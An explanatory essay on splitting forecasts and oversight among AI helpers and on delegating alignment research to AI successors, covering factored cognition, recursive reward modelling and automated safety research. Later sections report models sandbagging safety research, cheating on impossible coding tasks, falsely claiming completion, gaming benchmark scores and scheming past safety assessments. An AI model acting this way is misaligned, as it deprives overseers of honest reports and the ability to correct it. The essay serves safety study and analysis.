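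Many of the transit leaves are quantities, and a small error in one shifts the forecast without making it useless. Suppose the forecast multiplies the future population by the number of trips per person and by the share of those trips that use the line. If each figure has a typical error of 10% in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the forecast has a typical error of about 17%. If optimism makes every figure 10% too high, the forecast is 33% too high (1.1³ ≈ 1.33), and actual ridership is 25% below it. That is close to the average shortfall on past American projects, though that shortfall may have had other causes.

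### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well when the steps are small and clear. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

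Each call to GPT-4.1-mini handled one move. The model received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead, then went on to the next move. It completed the puzzle without an error.

If each answer is right with probability p, the system requires a lead of k votes, and the task has s steps, the chance of finishing without an error is

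(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

This formula assumes that errors are independent and, as a worst case, that all wrong answers are the same. With one error per thousand answers, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few extra votes.

The errors were not entirely independent. The first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format. Both were signs that the model had become confused, so repairing the format would have put more bad answers into the vote.

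This is strong evidence that splitting and voting can control errors in carrying out a plan, but the researchers supplied the plan, and every move had a single right answer that the model could usually find. If a hundred helpers voted on how often people will work from home in the 2040s, the result would mainly show which opinion was most common in their training.

Some newer systems let the model split the problem itself. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for splitting a problem into self-contained questions, which other model calls then answer without seeing the whole problem. The prompt labels earlier answers as verified and rules out recomputing them, so a mistake that gets past verification affects every question that depends on it.

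In the design studied in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a helper also returns its answer without its working. This means each model has less to read, but it could mislead whoever combines the answers into a forecast. "48,000 people live near the stations" and "people will work from home two days a week" would look equally reliable, though the first comes from a census and the second is a guess. A helper in the transit tree should therefore also return the source of its answer and how uncertain it is.

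### People who saw one step each

Researchers tested the idea on people before language models could do this work well. Ought called it factored cognition, which means dividing a reasoning task among many people who each see only a small part of it. In one trial, Ought (2020) tested whether such a group could judge claims about film reviews its members had not read.

In an experiment by Ought, an expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge estimated how likely one step was to hold, without seeing the other steps. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments.

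| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the system works, because Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results. Two other settings for the full arguments gave 59% and 55%. At the best setting, the system accepted only one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. Ought could not tell whether the full arguments worked better than the simpler ones.

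The reasons for the failures are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The review made their age clear through details spread over several passages, such as one character having finished college, but the opposing expert could not fit these into a short quotation. Another reviewer praised a film through a whole paragraph of description in which no single sentence showed much about the film's quality.

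Optimism in a consultants' report on the transit line could go unnoticed in the same way. Each assumption might be slightly favourable but defensible, so a helper who saw only one would have no reason to object. Ought expected larger trees to capture more of this kind of evidence. It might be simpler to have one helper read the whole report and check whether its assumptions all lean in one direction, but that helper would no longer be answering a small question.

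### Ruling out what an expert knows is wrong

Another approach leaves the question whole and divides the judging among specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) introduces partitioned supervision, in which each specialist says only whether an answer from her own field is right. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it is not heart disease.

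For a question with K possible answers, the organiser picks one at random and asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. Usually she rules it out. A model that gave the right answer will always have avoided the option she ruled out. A model that gave a wrong answer will have picked that option once in every K − 1 cases. If the model avoids the ruled-out option with frequency q, its accuracy is therefore

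(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Nobody needs to know the right answers to make this estimate, but in this example an organiser would need about 386 ruled-out options to match the precision of 100 right answers.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on medical abstracts, where it estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. The estimate was further off when the task was sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, at 26.6% instead of 21.7%. With so many options and such low accuracy, the formula would have needed about 65 times as many labels as the ordinary method, but it had only 15 times as many. In another test, the ruled-out options guided a program that designed workflows for AI agents, and its designs beat standard ones on three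 benchmarks. The team generated all the labels from known answers rather than using specialists, so the results do not show how often real experts would rule out the right option.

The city could use this method to test how well a model explains past shortfalls. Suppose the possible explanations for a line's low ridership are high fares, slow housing growth, unreliable trains and competition from ride-hailing. A fares specialist could compare actual fares with those in the forecast, and might rule out high fares without knowing the real cause. The questions would need careful wording, because the formula assumes exactly one right answer and a line may fall short for several reasons.

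The method does not work for the tenth-year forecast itself. If the options were four ranges of ridership, an engineer might rule out the highest because the trains could not carry so many people, but nobody could rule out the others yet. A model that avoided only the impossible range would have an estimated accuracy of 3 × 1 − 2 = 100%. The formula fails because the organiser can no longer choose at random which wrong answer to rule out.

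### Finding assumptions that fit the past

Leaf questions about the 2040s have no outcomes to learn from yet, though there is relevant history. Training a model on that history and then asking it about the future is risky, because several explanations may fit the past equally well. Which one the model learns will depend more on how neural networks learn than on what is plausible.

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which explains a method Christiano proposed in 2020, Beth Barnes illustrates the risk with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, a model may learn that a white background means "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. People shown both that explanation and "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" would prefer the second.

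Learning the prior uses this preference. It searches for a set of background notes that people find plausible and that would have helped them predict known cases. People then use the best notes to answer new questions. The search looks for the notes with the highest value of

ln(plausibility of the notes) + sum of ln(probability given to each known outcome).

For the transit line, suppose the records cover 20 past lines. One possible note says that forecasts run high because their sponsors want approval. People give it a 1 in 10 chance of being true, and those who assume it is true give the actual outcomes an average probability of about 70%. Another note says that lines named after colours do better. It fits the same outcomes slightly better, at 80%, but people give it only a 1 in 10,000 chance. The scores are

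sponsors: ln 0.1 + 20 × ln 0.7 ≈ −9.4

colours: ln 0.0001 + 20 × ln 0.8 ≈ −13.7.

The note about sponsors wins because it has the higher score. With 52 lines and the same percentages, the note about colours would win instead. That would be right if the pattern were real, but a search through millions of notes will also find some that fit by luck, so people need to give strange notes very low plausibility.

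People cannot rate millions of notes, so models learn to imitate the plausibility ratings people would give and the predictions they would make from each note. After the search, people use the notes it selects to forecast a sample of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate those forecasts. People therefore judge how the past applies to the future, and they can use assumptions that the records barely test, such as that a new form of transport appears every few decades.

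The main difficulty is writing the notes, which must contain everything useful that a neural network could learn from the data, in a form people can understand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also treats this as the central issue. Words may be enough for a rule about sponsors, but a written account of everything a network has learned about images would be enormous, and it is unclear how text could convey what a network has learned about protein folding. Barnes suggests using amplification or debate to help people consult very long notes.

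Barnes also considers replacing some of the text with a neural network whose parts carry labels such as "detects dog ears". People would then have to check that the part labelled "husky" does not detect snow instead. She calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm. Even if it worked, the basic version's forecasts would be only as good as those of people who had read the notes, and those readers may never become as skilled as someone who has practised on the cases for years.

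### Insight that may not divide

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety, which centred on amplification, would fail. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed several obstacles that he thought might be fatal. One was that some important kinds of thinking might be too large for a model to learn safely from a person, but impossible to split safely into smaller parts.

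A commenter suggested creative insight as an example. Someone who has worked on a problem for months may suddenly see the solution without knowing how she found it, so she can't write subquestions for the search. Similarly, an experienced planner might look at a street map and sense that few people will walk to a proposed station, but be unable to say which features gave her that impression.

Christiano replied that if ordinary reinforcement learning can produce creative behaviour, amplification can too. He compared amplification to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess. AlphaZero explores a small part of the tree of possible moves and trains a neural network to predict the result of that search. It then uses the network's quick judgements to search further. In the same way, helpers could laboriously solve small problems, and distillation would turn their work into intuition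 for larger ones.

Other commenters tested this reply on a simple search for a string of 0s and 1s that meets a condition. On short strings, a model might learn a shortcut for guessing the first digit. But if the model can't describe the shortcut, it can't use it to split up the search for a longer string. One commenter proposed also asking the helpers how likely each partial solution is to lead to a full one. This would let a model use its intuition without explaining it, although some shortcuts might still be lost.

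The comparison with AlphaZero is less reassuring for forecasts. The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaZero's intuitions can be tested against the result. As another commenter noted, nothing AlphaZero does can change or distort how the winner is calculated. When helpers search for a better ridership forecast, a person decides which result is best, and she may make the same errors they do.

Splitting a question finely enough to be safe may also leave helpers too little context to answer it well. Some of the prize money went to an argument that small pieces might protect each helper from a manipulative text without protecting the whole system. Helpers who see less may be less able to notice the manipulation, much as Ought's judges missed evidence scattered through a review.

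Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that a model able to call copies of itself can, in principle, solve any computable problem by splitting it, with each copy reading only a small amount of text. Even when the computation is exponentially long, the text each copy works with grows only in proportion to the exponent. They also trained models to split logic puzzles and small games of Go, and these models were more accurate on long problems than models that kept all their reasoning in a single text.

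However, the theorem does little to answer the objection about insight. The split it guarantees may involve an exponentially deep chain of calls, and copies may have to answer the same subquestion many times. The subquestions can follow a computation step by step, such as what a certain memory cell contains at a certain moment, and a planner could not use them to assess a transit line. The theorem also covers only problems that a computation can solve from the information supplied, which excludes predicting ridership in the 2040s.

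In practice, it matters more whether splitting a question loses skill that experienced people already have. The city could test this on questions that resolve soon, by comparing a veteran planner's forecasts of next month's bus boardings with forecasts that helpers assemble from parts using the same documents. If the planner is consistently more accurate, the tree is missing something she knows. The city could then look for where the tree goes wrong by asking her to forecast some of the intermediate quantities, such as boardings on a single route.

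## Delegating the checking to AI systems

If splitting the work into a tree of small questions misses something a veteran planner knows, a developer can instead keep the work whole and give the person judging it better help. In recursive delegation, that help comes from AI systems, which may hand parts of the checking to other AI systems. People then see less and less of the work and have to trust checkers that other checkers approved.

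### Helpers for the judge

Jan Leike and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. It starts with ordinary RLHF. When a task is too hard for people to compare answers unaided, the developer trains helper models on parts of the evaluation that people can judge. People then use the helpers to compare answers to the harder task. The developer trains a new model on their choices, and that model can become a helper for an even harder task.

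In the transit case, a member of the council's staff may be unable to tell which of two ridership reports is better. But she can tell whether a model has matched a population figure to the right page of the city's plan, or correctly listed the assumptions in a chapter of the consultants' report. The developer trains a helper model for each task. She uses the helpers' findings to compare whole reports, and her choices train a model to write better ones. That model could later help people judge a plan for the city's entire transport network, which depends on many such forecasts.

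Leike and colleagues gave the example of designing a computer chip. Few people can judge a design by looking at it, but AI helpers could simulate the chip's speed, calculate how much heat it would give off and search the design for security flaws.

The method assumes that judging work is easier than doing it, and that people can train a helper for each part of the judging. Both assumptions are plausible for the chip because a simulator can test most of what matters. They are less plausible for the ridership forecast. People can't train a helper to predict how closely the 2040s will resemble the past, because they can't tell when its predictions are right.

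A helper's blind spots also affect any model trained with its help. If the helper that lists assumptions tends to leave out future population, the staff member will rarely question that figure. Reports that overestimate future population will then win comparisons, and the model trained on those comparisons will become the next helper.

### Judging summaries of unread books

OpenAI ran an early test of the idea on novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people judged a summary against the text it was written from, so they could supervise the training without reading the whole book.

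The final summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of human-written summaries. Many of the others left out important details or missed the wider context. A judge who sees only section summaries cannot tell when one of them has omitted a clue.

The test was also easier than delayed verification, because anyone who doubts a summary can check it by reading the book in a few days instead of waiting ten years, as they would have to with a ten-year forecast.

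OpenAI later trained models to help people check work by criticising it. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues found that model-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted. They also found signs that models could detect flaws that their criticisms left out. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained a model to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. These results are encouraging, but a reviewer can confirm a reported bug in code the same day.

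### AI systems that assess their successors

Developers now hope to delegate alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, to AI systems themselves. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this might go. The current AI, Agent N, works with people on methods for making its successor, Agent N+1, safe. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the research in each round.

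Each assessment in a long chain must be very reliable. If each has a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier ones were, the chance of ten right assessments in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. One wrong assessment also puts an unsafe system among the assessors. Bowkis and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that each assessment estimate whether people will be able to check Agent N+1's research well enough to rely on it in the next round.

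Much of the concern about this plan has been that a scheming model would sabotage the research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that one leading model has quietly done worse on such work than it could. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent intends any harm. They set aside both sabotage and the case in which researchers fail to find a solution and know it.

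The argument depends on two tasks that are hard to supervise. One is deciding what test results imply about a system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. The other is combining many uncertain results into a single probability.

In an early stage of automation, agents run experiments and people decide what the results mean. Even then, the agents' work involves judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and how to report what it finds. In a later stage, agents invent the measures of safety and write the assessments. Any flaw in a measure then affects all the research aimed at improving scores on it.

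### Why reviewers would miss the errors

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find.

The first reason is optimisation pressure. Training a model on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Experiments with human evaluators and with simulated customers give some support for this, though mostly in small models.

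Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Anyone who noticed this could fix it in seconds.

The third reason is that agents' results are more closely related than those of human researchers, because the agents share training data, training methods and often the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The fourth is that an assessment may cite far more research than a human team could produce, which creates more hidden connections between results and leaves reviewers less time for each result.

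Finally, making a superintelligent system safe may require arguments that people cannot follow at all. This is the most speculative of the five, since nobody has yet produced such an argument. It would also be the hardest to deal with, because better reviewers would not help.

Current models produce errors for reviewers to find. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed a task in 29% of samples. They accept that many of these errors are fairly easy to catch today.

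In most fields, failed experiments later expose errors that reviewers miss. There is less chance of catching errors in a safety assessment this way. If the assessment is too optimistic, the developer deploys the system before anyone discovers the mistake, which may only become apparent through a catastrophe. The agents would therefore have to get these judgements right the first time.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

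Combining the evidence can go wrong even if every paper is sound. Imagine that an assessor starts with even odds that Agent N+1 is safe, and then reads ten papers that each double the odds in its favour. If the papers are independent, the odds become

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

which is a 0.1% chance that the system is unsafe. But perhaps all ten depend on the same theory of how training shapes a model's character, and each doubles the odds only because it repeats the support that this theory provides. The second paper then adds nothing to the first, and the odds are 2 to 1. The chance that the system is unsafe is one in three.

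Real cases would usually lie between these extremes. Suppose that after reading the papers, the assessor still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong. If it is right, the papers count as independent evidence. If it is wrong, they are worthless and the odds return to even. The chance that the system is unsafe is then

0.9 × 1/1,025 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 5%,

about 50 times the figure for independent papers. Another thousand papers built on the same theory could not bring it below 5%. Only research that tests the theory itself could do that.

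Bowkis and colleagues point out that an assessor who compares the papers two at a time can miss such connections, because a group of papers may be connected even when no two of them are. For example, if either exactly one of three papers contains a serious flaw or all three do, and the four possible patterns are equally likely, then each paper has a 50% chance of being flawed and any two look independent. Yet all three are flawed 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they were independent.

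The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

Existing methods of supervision were not designed for safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate, argue that debate and question trees rely on people being able to judge each part correctly and combine the parts in a simple way, as in a logical proof. The parts of a safety assessment, however, are probabilities that depend on one another.

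One way to make the evidence easier to review is to use diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, as engineers who write safety cases already do. An agent could also pick out a few key papers for people to study closely, but then people would have to trust its choice. A more ambitious idea is to have agents replace a large body of research with a few new experiments that capture its lessons. Researchers could score this condensed version by how well another agent, having read nothing else, predicts the conclusions of the original papers. However, an agent could predict those conclusions perfectly even if the papers were wrong.

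### Automated researchers with a score to raise

AI systems already do some alignment research well. In Anthropic's experiment of early 2026, agents worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The experiment measured how much they recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a strong model that scores 75% with weak labels has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. The agents reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

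A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems in small open models, with five agents working on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor checked its code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

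The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. The program combined these scores using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on even one benchmark.

| Problem | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed reward | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
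| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best methods also improved results on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is strong evidence that agents can find real fixes for problems that researchers can measure. The two smallest gains are on problems that matter a great deal to the city council, which needs a model that admits what it doesn't know and doesn't just agree with what the council already believes.

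Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven problems the researchers chose, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods per problem and learn from each score, while the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' best result is also likely to be partly due to luck, since it was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

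A further experiment resembled one link in the chain of successors. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version, which needed only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind the model it helped train on an index of general capability, so the result is weak evidence about larger gaps. The audit also covered only the ten problems, and avoiding them is a small part of making a system safe.

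A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from an attempt confirmed as cheating. But Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, and in the automated audits of the small models, Sonnet 4.6 both questioned the model and judged its replies. A blind spot shared by these related models could affect the research, the monitoring and the audit together, which is the kind of connection Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

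### Choosing what to work on

Researchers also have to judge which projects deserve their time, and a project's results may take years to arrive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, both written by a model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident. The team estimated that another researcher would agree with their choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

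With only 92 pairs, random guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. The result is therefore weak evidence that even Fable 5 did better than chance.

The labels are opinions too, because nobody has carried out the proposals and waited to see which ones helped. If experienced researchers share a mistaken view of what matters, a model that judges the proposals more accurately will score lower. Agreement of 77% on cases chosen for their clarity suggests that the researchers would often disagree on harder ones.

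Models do much better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem and had them choose a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt by a human expert, meaning it reached the same score with about 43% of the computing. The 2.3 figure is a rough estimate from eight tasks, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have risen more slowly, at the same pace as before, so models seem to be improving more in how efficiently they reach good results than in how good those results are.

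TASTE and TasteVal measure different things. In TasteVal, a poor experiment produces a poor result within hours and the model can change course, while in TASTE the model has only the text of two proposals.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI models with the papers that scientists published the following year. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, with the smallest gap for presentation and the largest for expected chance of success. Work is harder to judge when it looks better than it is. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

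Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents propose and rank small experiments in language research, then had another agent attempt all 415. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but they were not clearly better than the experiments the agents had written down first.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee good work on real projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of general capability.

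### What a benchmark supplies

The August study succeeded partly because a program measured how well each method worked and gave the agents the results. To see how much this feedback matters, suppose the agents had proposed the same 150 methods with no benchmark, and a judge had picked the winner. Assume the judge had a 60% chance of choosing the better of any two methods, which was Fable 5's rate of agreement on TASTE.

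Suppose a judge comparing two methods picks the better one 60% of the time. If the methods' true quality and the judge's assessments both follow bell curves, the correlation between them is about 0.31. The best of 150 methods is on average about 2.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, and an accurate benchmark would find it. The method the judge rates highest would be only about 0.31 × 2.6 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the judge were right 77% of the time, its top choice would be about 2.0 standard deviations better.

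This comparison still makes the work without a benchmark look better than it should, because it assumes that the agents would have thought of the same methods, when in fact they built on whatever had scored well. It also treats the judge's errors as random, but an agent that learns what the judge likes can improve her opinion of a method without improving the method. More searching then makes the results worse.

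Benchmarks have this weakness too, but researchers can sometimes correct it with a broader set of tests. Chen and colleagues found that agents produced methods that worked elsewhere when they tried to improve results on several benchmarks at once, but not when they tried to improve results on only one. A new kind of failure may have no benchmark, and researchers would need to understand the failure before they could write one.

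The same difficulty arises when developers train agents on research that can be checked and hope the skill will carry over to research that can't, much like training forecasters on questions that resolve soon. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a developer trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then asks it to design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to make very accurate predictions about something else.

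Researchers could partly test such transfer using finished research. They could give agents the notes and early results of projects completed after the agents' training text ends, ask them to continue the work, and compare their judgement with what happened. They could also use questions that experts can settle but ordinary reviewers cannot, and see which methods help the reviewers most. These tests would reveal some bad judges, but they would not include problems that no human expert has yet solved.

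### When agents check one another in teams

A developer who delegates a large project will probably use many agents at once. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced solutions that worked better than those of individual agents but departed further from what people would want.

In a team, each agent may also leave the checking to the others, as people in groups sometimes do. Adding checkers can then reduce the number of errors found. Suppose an agent working alone finds 80% of errors, but each of two agents finds only 50% because it relies on the other. Even if their misses are independent, the two together find only 75%.

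A developer could reduce this risk cheaply by making one agent responsible for each check, and should probably do so before adding more reviewers.

Agents in a team may also think alike, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on checkers making different mistakes. In the August study, agents working on the same problem mostly chose the same training method. For example, 95% of their methods for reducing power seeking trained the model on preferences between answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents following the dominant approach in earlier research.

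Keeping the agents apart would not fully solve this, because they would still read the same papers. They would also lose access to one another's findings, which seem to help automated researchers. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading one another's results, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from about 23% to 17%, though this was a single run.

### Whether to hand over the research

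The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for automating alignment research in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work, and that people are too few and too slow to do it once AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. His first goal is an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and the AI would then help with the remaining work of making superintelligence safe.

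Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some tasks can be judged by whether a number goes up. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of doing so through experiments. For conceptual work, such as arguments about how a superintelligent system would behave, people can do little more than think about whether it seems right. He proposes automating experiments and formal proofs first, and using the large amount of research this produces to improve methods of supervision, tools for reading a model's internal workings and ways to detect scheming. Those improvements would make it safer to automate the conceptual work.

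Carlsmith anticipates the objection that people already judge one another's research without such tools. A scientist usually has good reason to believe that her colleagues are trying to find the truth. With an AI, she may lack that evidence and have to rely on the research itself, so the same standard of reviewing gives less assurance. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies in every field need to evaluate AI work and will invest in doing it well. But the solutions may arrive too late, and mistakes in other fields usually do less harm.

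The August results support the first step of his plan. Agents are already useful on alignment problems that have a score, which is sooner than many people would have expected. Bowkis and colleagues dispute the second step because judging whether a new supervision method will work on a much stronger system is itself hard to supervise. Researchers can test the method on weaker systems, where failures are visible and harmless, but those tests don't show when it will stop working. A trial on the stronger system could end in a catastrophe that nobody would have a chance to learn from.

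Human researchers face the same lack of feedback and would also have to combine connected evidence, so this reply does not show that automation makes things worse. How strong the reply is depends on whether AI research would make people confident too early. The gap between how promising AI proposals look and how likely they are to succeed is some reason to think it could. The case for starting with checkable research is still good, but it doesn't justify treating a growing number of successful experiments as permission to hand over the rest.

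Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification and helped develop RLHF, is pessimistic about current methods and expects developers to depend on AI for better ones. Patel (2026) summarises his view in *Paul Christiano*, introducing their November 2026 conversation. On this view, fixing flawed rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving themselves.

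Despite that hope, Christiano wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, according to Patel. In the interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. Two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently.

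Carlsmith also thinks restraint matters, because even excellent automated researchers would need time to do the work. A slower pace would help with checking too. If months passed between generations, the developer could discover some errors in a safety assessment before relying on the new system to assess its successor.
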